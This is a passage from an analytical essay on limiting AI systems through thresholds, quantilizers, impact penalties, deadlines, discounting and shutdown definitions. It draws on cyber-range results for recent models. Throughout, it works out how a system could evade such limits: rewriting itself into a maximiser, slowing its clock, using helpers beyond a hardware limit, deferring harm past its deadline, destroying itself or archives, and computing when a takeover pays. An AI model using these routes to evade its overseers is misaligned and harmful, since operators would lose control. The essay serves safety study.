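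Under the same rule, the chess design can count as a task if the goal is to follow a plan with at least a 60 per cent chance of beating the champion, but not if the goal is to maximise that chance. However, the rule limits effort only once a plan reaches 60 per cent, and a system that starts with a 5 per cent chance may need enormous resources to get there. If no available plan reaches 60 per cent, the rule doesn't determine what the system should do.

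It also leaves the workshop unprotected. Flooding the whole room has a well over 95 per cent chance of filling the cauldron, so that plan passes too. So does a plan that fills the cauldron by 1pm and destroys the world at 2pm. Because of the deadline, the destruction has no effect on the broomstick's utility. A person would count a flooded workshop as a loss and a death as a far greater one, but the broomstick's utility function includes neither.

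A threshold on the overall goal also doesn't limit the programs that make up the system. Arbital gives the example of a subprocess that tries to improve memory efficiency "as far as possible". There is always another improvement for that subprocess to make, even if the overall goal requires only a 0.95 probability that the cauldron is full. A program that estimates this probability could cause worse trouble. If its job is to be as accurate as possible, more cameras, computers and tests would still help it long after the estimate has passed 0.95. Each subprocess therefore needs its own stopping point. So does each helper system, because a second broomstick with no deadline will go on pouring after the first has stopped.

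### Satisficers that become maximisers

A system that follows the threshold rule is a satisficer: it accepts any plan that is good enough and doesn't look for the best. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer able to rewrite itself may not remain one. His example has a utility equal to the number of paperclips it makes and a target of 9, so it is content once it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten. The argument rests on an inequality:

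E(U, if a maximiser of U exists) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer of U exists)

A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes makes a worse one. A satisficer could reach its target by working out a complicated plan, but if it can easily rewrite itself, it is simpler to become a maximiser and leave the planning to its new self. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximisers unless designers find very good ways to forbid this change.

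Readers of the post pointed out that a satisficer already above its target has nothing to gain by becoming a maximiser, so the inequality doesn't show that it *prefers* to change. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser would also meet the target, so the satisficer is indifferent and needs some way to break the tie. This claim is weaker than the title of his post, but it is still worrying, because carrying ten buckets and building a maximising broomstick both pass the 0.95 test, and the test gives the satisficer no reason to choose the buckets.

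A commenter called BruceyB found a case in which the satisficer does have to change. Sally, whose target is 9 paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects

½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

which is below her target. As a maximiser she would hold out for the 10 and expect

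½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

so she rewrites herself. Other readers answered that a satisficer which chose its whole strategy in advance could simply plan to refuse the 9. That is true, but in this game it would then behave exactly as a maximiser does. The example works because 9 is also the highest expected score available. With a target of 8.5, Sally could stay as she was. Designers can avoid her problem by setting the target well below the best the system can do, provided they know roughly what that is.

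The target also has to apply to a utility with an upper limit. Another reader noted that a one in 10^100 chance of making 10^101 paperclips has an expected value of 10, so it meets a target of 9 even though it almost certainly produces nothing. The cauldron function rules out such gambles because it never exceeds 1. But a designer needs both the limit and the target, because the original broomstick had a limit without a target and kept pouring.

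A satisficer still needs a way to choose among the plans that meet its target. If it takes the quickest, it becomes a maximiser of speed. If it takes the one that requires the least effort from it, it may hand the job to a helper whose effort isn't counted. Armstrong considered requiring that expected utility never fall below the target afterwards, but the system could meet that requirement by shutting out new information once it reached the target, since nothing could then lower its estimate.

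*Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* describes systems that aim for an expected value exactly equal to a target. A broomstick with a target of exactly 0.95 could carry ten buckets about 96 per cent of the time and do nothing otherwise. It would have no reason to add buckets, because exceeding the target would also count as failure. But plans with very different side effects can have the same expected value, and the target doesn't determine which of them the system chooses.

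Researchers have begun to use thresholds with language models. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents SITAlign, a method that maximises one objective while keeping the others above minimum acceptable levels. The paper leaves to future work whether this prevents a model from exploiting flaws in its scoring. Because SITAlign still maximises its main objective, it wouldn't stop the broomstick in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" from pouring more water.

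### Quantilizers

A satisficer could also break ties at random, which would be fairly safe if nearly all the plans it might pick were harmless. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, developed this idea in a 2016 workshop paper on what she called quantilizers. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution D, such as the probability that a person would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, weighted by D. With q at 0.1, it picks from the best tenth of what people might do.

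Leaving aside a small adjustment at the cut-off, an action a in the top fraction has probability D(a)/q, and every other action has probability zero. A quantilizer therefore never takes an action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. Let c(a) be the harm from action a that the utility function leaves out, with c(a) never negative, and let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes a. Then

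Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a)

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's results, gives the limit as 10 times the base cost for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. It adds that quantilizing is the best strategy that keeps costs within this limit.

Suppose that one in 100,000 of the plans people might use to fill the cauldron would wreck the building, and that this plan is also the surest way to fill the cauldron. On a scale where a full cauldron is worth 1, the damage is 1,000. The expected damage from a system that imitates people is 1,000/100,000 = 0.01. A quantilizer's expected damage is at most 0.1 at q = 0.1, and at most 1 at q = 0.01. A maximiser chooses the plan every time, so the damage is 1,000.

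Quantilizing may not be worthwhile when people already do a task well, such as filling a cauldron. If their plans succeed 97 per cent of the time and the best tenth succeed 99.5 per cent of the time, setting q to 0.1 gains 0.025 and may add 0.09 in expected harm, so plain imitation is better. Quantilizing also gives little protection when human plans rarely succeed, as in beating the chess champion. If one human plan in a million would succeed, a quantilizer needs a q of two in a million for an even chance of winning, which raises the limit on expected harm to 500,000 times the base cost.

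*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out when the guarantee holds. Carey splits an action's true value into the stated utility U and a hidden part I, and assumes that I averages no worse than −k when people act. If I is never positive, a quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected U minus k/q, and no other strategy has a better guarantee. If I can be positive, the guarantee can fail. Suppose I is +100 for half of all human plans and −100 for the other half, so that its average is zero and k is zero. If the harmful half happens to rank higher on U, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 loses 100 every time.

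Carey says in a companion post, *When to use quantilization*, that for fully general tasks the hidden part could be unlimited in both directions, because actions have complex effects far into the future. In that case, only pure imitation has any guarantee. For narrower tasks, he thought the question needed experiments.

Carey's own experiments used three simulated environments in which the stated reward differed from the real aim. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but earned reward for being far to the right. In another, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which a player could score without limit by trapping the ball between two bumpers. He trained the quantilizers on 901, 3,835 and 380 recorded human runs respectively, and compared them with imitators and ordinary reinforcement learners.

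The reinforcement learners exploited the flawed reward in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the hopper leaned over and fell, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than the reinforcement learners on the true aim every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation with the car and at pinball, even though pinball was the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilizing beats the baselines on these tasks is too generous.

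Quantilizing partly answers Armstrong's worry about self-rewriting. MIRI points out that a quantilizer will rarely hand its decisions to a maximiser if doing so is very unlikely under the base distribution. This depends on whose behaviour the distribution describes, since some engineers routinely build powerful optimisers. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers too. It also asks where a trustworthy base distribution would come from, and warns that lowering q may seem to improve performance until the system suddenly fails.

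Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a harm requires one particular choice at each of ten steps. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that chooses afresh at each step can make that sequence up to 10^10 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Quantilizing once over whole plans limits the factor to 10, but a machine that runs for a year then needs a base distribution over year-long plans.

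The LessWrong wiki's entry *Quantilization* calls the idea more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Yet best-of-N sampling, a common way of using language models, comes close to it. A model writes N answers and a scoring program picks the highest-rated one. An answer can win only if the model writes it at least once, so its probability of winning is at most N times its probability in a single draw, which is Taylor's limit with q = 1/N.

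Experiments with language models show the trade-off she described. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the expected true reward of the chosen answer eventually falls as N rises, because selection increasingly favours answers that the scoring program overrates. The study finds the N at which true reward peaks and proposes stopping there. If the score always conflicts with true quality, the best policy in the study is to use the model's ordinary answers, which is consistent with Carey's case for imitation. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes subtracting a penalty from the scores of untypical answers. This method still chooses among N samples, so the limit of N times the base probability still applies.

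### Penalties on side effects

Neither a threshold nor a quantilizer measures what happens to the workshop. An impact penalty does. The broomstick's score becomes U − λ × impact, where λ sets the weight of the penalty. In the Stanford talk, Yudkowsky considers measuring impact as the distance between the world after an action a and the world if the system did nothing, written Ø:

impact(a) = Σ ‖xᵢ(a) − xᵢ(Ø)‖

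Each xᵢ is one feature of the world, such as the position of a particle. If we count only buckets of water moved and set λ to 0.001, ten buckets score 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 and twenty score 0.999 − 0.02 = 0.979. The penalty stops the broomstick at ten and gives it a reason not to flood the room.

The main failure is that the penalty also counts the work's benefits. Yudkowsky's example is a machine that cures a patient's cancer and then makes sure the patient still dies, so that the death statistics don't change. The broomstick would have a similar incentive. If it did nothing, Mickey would carry the water himself, so his free afternoon counts as an impact. The broomstick can reduce the penalty by keeping him busy, or by hiding the full cauldron from him so that he behaves as though nobody had filled it.

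Armstrong tried to avoid this problem in *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*. He imagined an AI that builds a paperclip inside a sealed box, which explodes an hour after the experiment begins. A random device determines whether the AI's program runs, and a penalty measures how far the probabilities of later events differ between the two cases. He hoped the AI would build a paperclip and do little else.

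Commenters found that the penalty had no obviously safe setting. If people learn that the AI built the paperclip, they will act differently, which changes the future, so a heavy penalty makes the AI do nothing useful. A light penalty may allow it to build the paperclip and then quietly take over the world to stop anyone finding out. Armstrong replied that in his example nobody observes the box or is likely to detect the paperclip, and he left the problem of getting useful work out of the AI for later.

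A later method, attainable utility preservation, measures impact by how much an action changes the system's ability to achieve a set of other goals. Flooding the workshop would score badly because it would also stop the broomstick from, say, sweeping the floor. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, list three weaknesses: designers must calculate the best achievable result for each extra goal, they have no principled way to set λ, and the method doesn't guarantee a limit on how often harm occurs. Their version replaces the extra goals with scores from weaker overseers and raises λ after each harmful outcome. In tests on language-model agents, it kept violations close to the chosen rate. This is useful for frequent, minor harms, but raising λ after a disaster that can happen only once would be too late to help.

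This kind of penalty compares each action with doing nothing, which language-model agents rarely choose. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) gave agents an explicit option to quit risky or ambiguous tasks. Safety improved considerably and helpfulness fell only slightly, but most of the agents had a "compulsion to act" that only specific instructions could overcome.

Kovalenko and Redchych label each software tool by how reversible its effects are, instead of measuring impact. A tool may only read data, change it in a way that people can later correct, or do something irreversible, such as sending an email or paying for an order. An agent should ask before any irreversible action and never repeat one that would create a duplicate. Training small language models on examples of this behaviour raised one model's task success from 53 to 99 per cent on familiar kinds of task, and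 from 74 to 83 per cent in an online shop absent from its training. The caution transferred less well. Models that hadn't seen the labels learned to ask before using particular tools, but asked much less often when the tools were new. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little.

Even a perfect measure of impact would conflict with the broomstick's deadline. If the penalty covers only changes before 1pm, it doesn't count a flood that begins at 2pm. If it also covers later changes, then events after 1pm affect the broomstick's utility again, and the broomstick has a reason to act before 1pm to influence what happens afterwards.

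## Does a deadline remove the reason to seek power?

The broomstick ignores a flood at 2pm because nothing after 1pm affects its utility. The main argument for giving a system a deadline relies on the same indifference. Seizing other people's computers, money or institutions takes time, and most of the benefit comes later. If the benefit comes after the deadline, it adds nothing to the system's utility, so the system has no reason to begin.

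A forum post, *Can time preferences make AI safe?*, applies this to an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. It treats deception as an investment, in which the oracle gives up some utility while carrying out a plan and gains far more once the plan has worked. If the oracle's utility function drops to zero before then and stays there, the oracle would only lose utility by deceiving people. It might even tell people about the plan, since an honest answer earns utility now and the plan is useless to it. The post suggests that such an oracle could help monitor other AIs.

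### How short the deadline must be

Suppose ordinary work earns a system 1 unit of utility an hour. A takeover earns nothing for 100 hours, while the system carries it out, and 1,000 units an hour after that. If the deadline is T hours away, the takeover is worthwhile when

1,000 × (T − 100) > T

which means when T is more than about 100.1 hours. With a deadline of 100 hours, the system earns 100 units by working and nothing by taking over. With a deadline of 101 hours, it earns 101 units by working and 1,000 by taking over.

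If a more capable system needs only 10 hours for the takeover, the longest safe deadline shrinks to about 10 hours. More generally, if a takeover lasts D hours and then multiplies output by R, it becomes worthwhile once the deadline passes

D × R / (R − 1)

This is twice D for a takeover that only doubles output, and barely more than D for one that multiplies output by 1,000. The safe deadline is therefore roughly the length of the fastest takeover the system could manage, so to choose it, designers need to know how quickly a system that may be cleverer than they are could gain power.

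A risk of failure makes little difference to the threshold. If the 100-hour takeover succeeds only once in 100 attempts and otherwise earns nothing, its expected return after the first 100 hours is still 10 units an hour, and the threshold rises only to about 111 hours. Ordinary work is at least as good whatever the deadline only if the chance of success is one in 1,000 or lower.

Omohundro's chess machine has a year, or 8,760 hours, which rules out only very slow takeovers. Its utility depends on one game at the end, so it would lose only some study time by spending 100 hours on a takeover. The single game does limit how much it can gain, since no amount of power can make one win worth 1,000 wins. But if extra computers would raise its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.9, the deadline leaves it plenty of time to get them.

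### What an AI can do in a day

Nobody has measured how long a takeover would take. The closest evidence comes from tests of how well AI models break into computer networks, which would be only one part of a takeover. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack on the network has 32 steps, and AISI estimates people would need 20 hours to finish it.

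In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10.

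The 20 hours are human hours, whereas a deadline limits the machine's own running time. Digital Today, a Korean news site, describes an AISI test in which GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve a problem that might take a human expert about 12 hours. At that rate, a one-hour deadline would leave time for about 70 hours of expert work. The rate varies a great deal from task to task, so a designer can't use a single ratio to convert human hours into machine hours.

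In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median times as 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. A 24-hour deadline would have stopped a typical GPT-6 Astra run well before it succeeded, but a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run would have succeeded with more than eight hours left.

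The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Since its experts were so wrong about a test they designed themselves, a designer's estimate of the fastest possible takeover deserves little trust.

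These tests measured the models' ability to attack, not their motive, because the researchers told them to do it. The tests were also easier than many real attacks. The Last Ones had no active defenders. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff, and according to Help Net Security, a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. Breaking into a small network is much less than taking over anything important, but models can now do it quickly enough that a one-day deadline would not rule it out.

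### Discounting the future

Designers can also make the value of future events fade gradually. With a half-life of h hours, an event t hours away has a weight of

2^(−t/h)

so an event one half-life away counts half as much as one now, and an event ten half-lives away counts about a thousandth as much.

A rough estimate on an AI safety forum applies this discount to a system that makes paperclips. The Earth contains about 6 × 10^27 grams of matter. The estimate adds a couple of orders of magnitude for the benefit of working undisturbed, which puts the gain from taking over the world at about 10^30. Since 2^100 is also about 10^30, the discount outweighs the gain if even the fastest takeover would take more than 100 half-lives, which is 100 seconds for a half-life of one second and 100 days for a half-life of one day.

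Discounting is robust to large errors in the estimated gain. If the true figure were 10^60, the safe length would only double, to 200 half-lives. Discounting is much less robust to errors about speed. In the earlier example, the takeover multiplies output by 1,000, so it is worthwhile if it takes less than about ten half-lives. The half-life must therefore be about 10 hours or less to prevent a 100-hour takeover. If the system learns to take over in 10 hours, the half-life must be about one hour or less.

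*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tested how discounting changes a simple agent's choices. At each step, the agent could take a reward of 4 at once or work towards a reward of 1,000 that took six steps to reach. The researchers varied the discount factor γ, the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. With γ at 0.4 or below, the agent always took the small reward and earned 792 over 200 steps. At 0.6 or above, it always worked towards the large one and earned 33,000. At 0.5, its choices were mixed. The agent had a perfect model of its small environment, so these thresholds don't apply to real systems, but the experiment shows that a small change in the discount factor can change behaviour abruptly.

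Lattimore and Hutter explain in *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) that one justification for a constant discount factor is that the agent has a fixed chance of dying at each step and doesn't care about anything after its death. Discounting is then equivalent to having a deadline at an unknown time. Conversely, a system that is unsure of its deadline weights each future hour by the probability that the deadline has not yet passed. Under Cromwell's rule, which forbids assigning zero probability to anything logically possible, that probability stays above zero, so the weights decline gradually even if the actual deadline is sharp.

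### Short steps, free plans and long shots

The takeover in the example requires the system to stop ordinary work for 100 hours. But if gaining power also produces output, the system doesn't have to wait for a return. A trading program, for instance, might aim to have as much money as possible an hour from now. Its profits count towards that goal and also give it more capital to trade with. If its capital grows by 10 per cent an hour, it will have nearly 14,000 times as much after 100 hours, without ever planning more than an hour ahead.

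When power and output compete for the same resources, discounting gives better protection. With a half-life of 10 hours, the weight of future output falls by about 7 per cent an hour, so investing resources in growth instead of output is worthwhile only if they grow by more than about 7 per cent an hour. A designer therefore has to know how fast the system's power could grow as well as how long a takeover would last.

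Discounting also leaves a reason to seek power when doing so takes no extra time or resources. The forum proposal describes a paperclip maker that could start a scheme for world domination with a ten-minute phone call, but would rather spend the ten minutes making paperclips. Suppose the scheme would yield 10^27 paperclips after six months, and the half-life is one day. The discounted gain is about 10^−28 of a paperclip, so almost any loss of production outweighs it. But if the system has to make the call anyway, and can start the scheme without giving up any production, even that tiny gain is a reason to do so. A strict deadline handles this case better because the gain is exactly zero, which removes the reason to start the scheme but gives the system no reason to avoid it.

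A system might also bet on very unlikely ways to gain a great deal before the deadline. Suppose it sees a one-in-a-million chance that a galaxy's worth of resources would let it send 10^30 paperclips back in time. The expected gain is 10^24 paperclips, far more than it could make by ordinary means. Designers could program it to be certain that time travel is impossible, but it would then ignore any evidence to the contrary. It is simpler to cap utility, as the cauldron function does. With a cap of 10 paperclips, the expected gain from the same bet is at most 0.00001 paperclips.

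A designer can combine the cap, the deadline and an impact penalty so that one still works if another fails. How much this helps depends on whether they fail for separate reasons. A mistaken model of the world could make the system wrong about the date, the number of paperclips and its impact all at once.

### Power-seeking at different discount rates

Each of these examples starts from a particular goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied how common the incentive to gain power is across many goals. They used Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a limited number of states. The agent's action sets the odds of each next state, and a reward function gives every state a number. The agent's power in a state is roughly the average reward it could obtain from there if it pursued each of many reward functions as well as possible.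 Shutdown is a terminal state, which the agent can never leave.

The proofs work by rearranging rewards. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and going right leaves open a copy of every option on the left plus at least one more. For any reward function that makes left better, we can swap the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their copies, and right becomes better. Right is therefore optimal for at least as many arrangements of the rewards as left. In these proofs, "most" goals means most arrangements, which may be quite unlike the goals designers choose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but add that avoiding bad power-seeking incentives may be difficult.

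When one set of options contains an exact copy of another in this way, the tendency holds at every discount rate, so impatience doesn't remove it. But the paper describes the necessary symmetries as hard to satisfy. Its broader results, including the one about shutdown, apply when γ is 1 and the agent maximises its average reward over an endless future. That average depends only on where the agent ends up, not on rewards along the way. Shutdown is one place to end up, while staying on usually leaves many others, so most reward functions favour staying on. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid immediate death, even if they are unrelated to the game's normal score.

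The evidence is weaker for discount factors just below 1. Turner and colleagues prove that their measure of power changes smoothly with the discount factor, so an action that gains strictly more power than another at 1 also does so at values close enough to 1. They only conjecture that optimal agents in this range tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

With γ at zero, the agent cares only about the next state. Such an agent is equally likely to prefer left or right in the paper's main example if rewards are random and independent, because the extra options on the right come later. But staying on can still have an advantage, since even an agent that looks one step ahead benefits from having two possible next steps instead of one. With rewards drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the terminal state has power 1/2 at every discount rate, while one of the right-hand states has power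 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) similarly suggests that impatient agents might gather short-term power, while very patient ones might gather power that lasts.

These theorems all concern perfect decisions in finite worlds. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the approach to any decision rule that depends on the expected utility of outcomes. Such rules include satisficing as well as maximising, so a system isn't outside the theory just because it settles for a plan that is good enough.

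A bounded-duration utility function adds up a finite number of rewards, so its average reward over an endless future is zero whatever the system does, even if it shuts down on the first day. The average-reward theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that the system will resist shutdown after its deadline. It also can't settle what the system will do before then, when all of its utility is at stake.

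### Fixed deadlines and sliding windows

A short horizon can be a fixed deadline ("care only about what happens before 5pm") or a sliding window ("care only about the next hour"). The deadline stays at 5pm as the day goes on, while the window moves with the clock. At noon, a system with the sliding window places no value on what happens at 1.15, because its window ends at 1pm. At 12.30 the window ends at 1.30, so the system does value what happens at 1.15, although it has learned nothing new.

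This makes the system's preferences inconsistent over time. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent sticks to its plans in every environment only if the weights it later gives to future times are its original weights multiplied by a single positive number. A fixed deadline passes this test, because every remaining hour keeps a weight of 1 until 5pm. A sliding window fails, because the weight given to 1.15pm changes from 0 to 1, and multiplying 0 by any number still gives 0. The only sliding rule that passes is a constant discount factor, which scales all the weights equally over time.

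Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which a two-step window leads to endless delay. An agent can collect a reward of 1/2 now, 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the one after, and so on. It compares 1/2 now with 2/3 next and waits. At the next step it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again, so it never collects anything. Lamont and colleagues observed the same pattern in one experiment with hyperbolic discounting, a rule under which the weights on future rewards fall steeply at first and then more slowly. At each of 200 steps, the agent planned to take the small reward now and start working towards the large one at the next step, so it never started.

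A system that puts off its takeover forever may also put off its job forever. If it always values the next hour, it also always has something to lose by being off for that hour, whereas a system with a fixed deadline eventually has nothing to lose.

The time left before a fixed deadline also shrinks. A system with 200 hours has a reason to begin a 100-hour takeover on the first day, but not after 120 hours of work, when only 80 remain. A 50-hour sliding window rules out that takeover on every day. If the system improves until a takeover takes only 40 hours, the sliding window becomes unsafe from then on, but a fixed deadline is still safe if fewer than 40 hours remain.

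An agent that foresees its own inconsistency may accept a loss to prevent it. At noon, a system with a one-hour window would prefer its 12.30 self to keep optimising for the period up to 1pm. If it can rewrite itself, it has a reason to turn the sliding window into a fixed deadline. *Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009), a study of investment decisions, describes the opposite outcome. An investor who takes account of tomorrow's choices has to consider tomorrow's horizon, which is one day later, and may as well adopt it today. Repeating this step extends the horizon into the distant future.

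This extension makes sense for an investor who cares about later wealth and uses a short window for convenience. It doesn't follow for a system that places no value on anything outside its window, because such a system can predict its later choices without sharing the preferences behind them. An instruction to "think about the next hour" doesn't specify which kind of system the designer will get. A fixed deadline avoids this ambiguity, but it requires the system to know what time it is.

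### The clock

A system can't observe the date directly, so it estimates the time from a clock, messages or its own operations. *Can time preferences make AI safe?* suggests linking utility to an internal process that keeps pace with real time, or adding hardware based on a process that nobody can alter, such as radioactive decay.

Whether the system has a reason to tamper with its clock depends on what the deadline refers to. If utility stops at a real date, slowing the clock gains nothing and makes the system more likely to be wrong about the date, so it has a reason to keep the clock accurate. If utility stops when the clock shows a certain time, slowing the clock creates more time that counts. For example, if the deadline is 10 hours on the clock and the system slows the clock to one-twentieth of its normal speed, it has 200 real hours. By the earlier figures, the 100-hour takeover then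 earns 100,000 units, while honest work at normal clock speed earns 10.

Using radioactive decay as the clock doesn't solve this problem. The system can't change how fast atoms decay, but it may be able to interfere with the device that counts the decays. If it blocks half the particles with a sheet of metal, the count rises half as fast and the clock runs at half speed. It could also tamper with the wires and software that pass the count to the utility function.

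Designers could instead measure time by the system's own computing steps. But a system with a million steps left could then start a helper system, pause for a month and resume when the helper has finished. It would use almost none of its steps while the takeover went ahead.

The real date is therefore a better choice, provided that the designers can get the system to care about the date itself and not the reading. That still leaves honest doubt about the date. Suppose the deadline is 50 hours away, but the system sees a one-in-a-million chance that it is really 1,000 hours away. With a takeover that earns 1,000 units an hour after the first 100 hours, the expected gain is

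0.000001 × 1,000 × 900 = 0.9 units

Ordinary work earns about 50 units, so the system keeps working. If the takeover earned 10^30 units an hour, the same doubt would be enough to make the system choose it, so a cap on utility is useful here too.

### Damage that comes later

A system that ignores everything after a certain time also ignores the harm it causes after that time. An agent with a one-second horizon that wanted to throw a brick would not consider whether the brick would hit someone two seconds later. Shortening the deadline rules out more takeovers, but it also makes the system ignore more of the consequences of its ordinary actions.

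Tyler gives the example of a machine that values nothing after the year 2100 and so has no reason to protect the world after that date from its waste. Such a machine may also deliberately delay harm until after its deadline. Suppose that disposing of a chemical safely would lower the chess machine's utility by 2 units, while storing it in cheap drums that start to leak on day 400 would not lower it at all. A maximiser would choose the drums. If the drums would instead start to leak on day 360, within the year, and the leak would lower the machine's utility even slightly, the machine would have a reason to delay the leak by six days but no reason to prevent it.

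The system could treat money in the same way. It could borrow heavily, with repayment due on day 366, and spend the loan on preparing for the game. It could skip maintenance on its building or sell equipment that its owners will need the following year. A deadline can therefore increase the resources available to a system, because it gives the system a reason to take them from a future that doesn't affect its utility.

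Tyler compares this to a theory of ageing. Natural selection acts less strongly on harm that comes late in life, so it tends to delay the effects of damaging genes, and the damage builds up in old age. He adds that a machine can do this only if it has some idea of when it will stop. People could keep an ordinary machine uncertain by switching it off whenever they choose, but that won't help with a bounded-duration utility function, because the function specifies the end date.

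The obvious remedy, making the system care about the state of the world after the deadline, gives it a reason to control what happens then. An impact penalty that covers later changes has the same effect. Tyler suggests that the system might set up other machines to carry on for it. If the system cares only about the leak, it might guard the site for centuries.

His partial remedy is a quiet period before shutdown, in which the machine's utility depends on not doing the things that earned it utility before. This would give it a reason to finish what it was doing and tell its contractors to stop. If designers also penalised any damage that appeared during a 30-day quiet period, for example, the machine would have to prevent leaks for those 30 days. It would still have no reason to prevent a leak on day 31, and a longer quiet period would give it more time in which power could be useful.

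## Do limits on hardware hold, and what counts as the machine being off?

Tyler's quiet period would give the chess machine a reason to call off any contractors it was using. It may well use some, because the hardware clause stops it from leaving its computer but not from getting work done elsewhere. If it wins 60 per cent of the time on its own computer, and 90 per cent with the help of a chess program in a rented data centre, renting the data centre adds 0.3 to its expected utility and incurs no penalty, because the machine never leaves its computer. Omohundro expected the same kind of workaround from a system with a built-in revulsion against changing its own code. Such a system could build proxy agents to run the changed code.

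### Where the machine ends

To close this gap, designers have to decide what "the machine" includes. Tyler calls this the problem of the agent's identity. People usually draw their own boundary at the skin, although he notes that the biologist Richard Dawkins extended it in *The Extended Phenotype*. A program has no skin, and each boundary designers might choose has a drawback.

| What counts as the machine | What goes wrong |
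|---|---|
| Exact copies of its program | A copy with one changed line can run anywhere |
| Every program it writes | It can buy a chess program instead |
| Every computer that follows its instructions | It can pay a grandmaster to run the analysis |
| Everything that helps it win | The power station counts, so the machine breaks the hardware clause as soon as it starts |

If a hardware limit counted every computer that follows the machine's instructions, it would also cut the machine off from the internet, since each request for a web page makes another computer do some work. Designers might accept that for a chess program, but not for a system that has to order parts or answer customers.

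Tyler's second reason for a system to use helpers is defence. A system that has reason to avoid being stopped may spread its sensors and work among subcontractors, so that an attack on its main computer doesn't end the project. The one-year limit doesn't remove this motive before the deadline, because a machine that loses its computer in June can't win its game in December. If people then order the machine to turn itself off, its helpers may keep working on the original job.

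### When is it off?

One natural definition of "off" is that the machine takes no positive action after a set date. Tyler points out that designers then have to define "positive action". A machine that issues no commands after midnight may already have scheduled a payment for one o'clock, and it isn't obvious whether that payment counts.

A more serious problem is that this definition covers all later time, so the machine has to stay off. Suppose the penalty for running after the deadline is 100, and there is a 20 per cent chance that someone will eventually restart the machine. The expected loss is 20. If the machine wipes its disk, the chance might fall to 5 per cent and the expected loss to 5. If it destroys the computer and every backup, the chance might fall to 0.1 per cent and the expected loss to 0.1.

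The machine therefore has a reason to destroy itself, and in Tyler's extreme example it does so with a nuclear bomb. Even if the machine destroys nothing else, its owners can't reuse it. The time limit makes the problem worse, because damage that appears after the deadline doesn't lower the machine's utility. If the definition of the machine includes any copy of its program, the machine also has a reason to destroy the engineers' archive.

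Designers could shorten the period that the penalty covers. If it applies only to the first hour after the deadline, and the chance of a restart in that hour is one in 10,000, the expected loss is 0.01, so the machine would gain little by using explosives. The machine could run again in the second hour, but it would have no reason to arrange this because nothing that happens then affects its utility. A helper with its own goal could still have a reason to restart it. Utility indifference, the correction that makes stopping and continuing equally good, also removes the incentive to stay off, but designers still have to define the event that triggers the correction.

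### Tyler's remedies

Tyler thinks designers can handle these problems partly by spelling out the off state in laborious detail. He also recommends a quiet period, a wide sense of identity and regular inspection. He says these steps "should be pretty effective", but doesn't claim that they remove all risk.

The quiet period, when the machine has to refrain from its old work, helps operators detect helpers that it failed to stop, because any chess analysis that continues in those weeks must come from one of them. But a helper that pauses for 30 days and then resumes satisfies the rule as well as one that stops for good, so the machine will choose whichever is easier to arrange. The rule also has to cover supporting work. Otherwise, a helper that traded shares to pay for the data centre may carry on trading, because it never played chess.

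Numbers matter here too. If the machine has 1,000 helpers and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of obeying the order to stop, the chance that all of them obey is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

so there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one carries on. A penalty for each surviving helper would encourage the machine to make fewer of them, but also to hunt down any that didn't reply.

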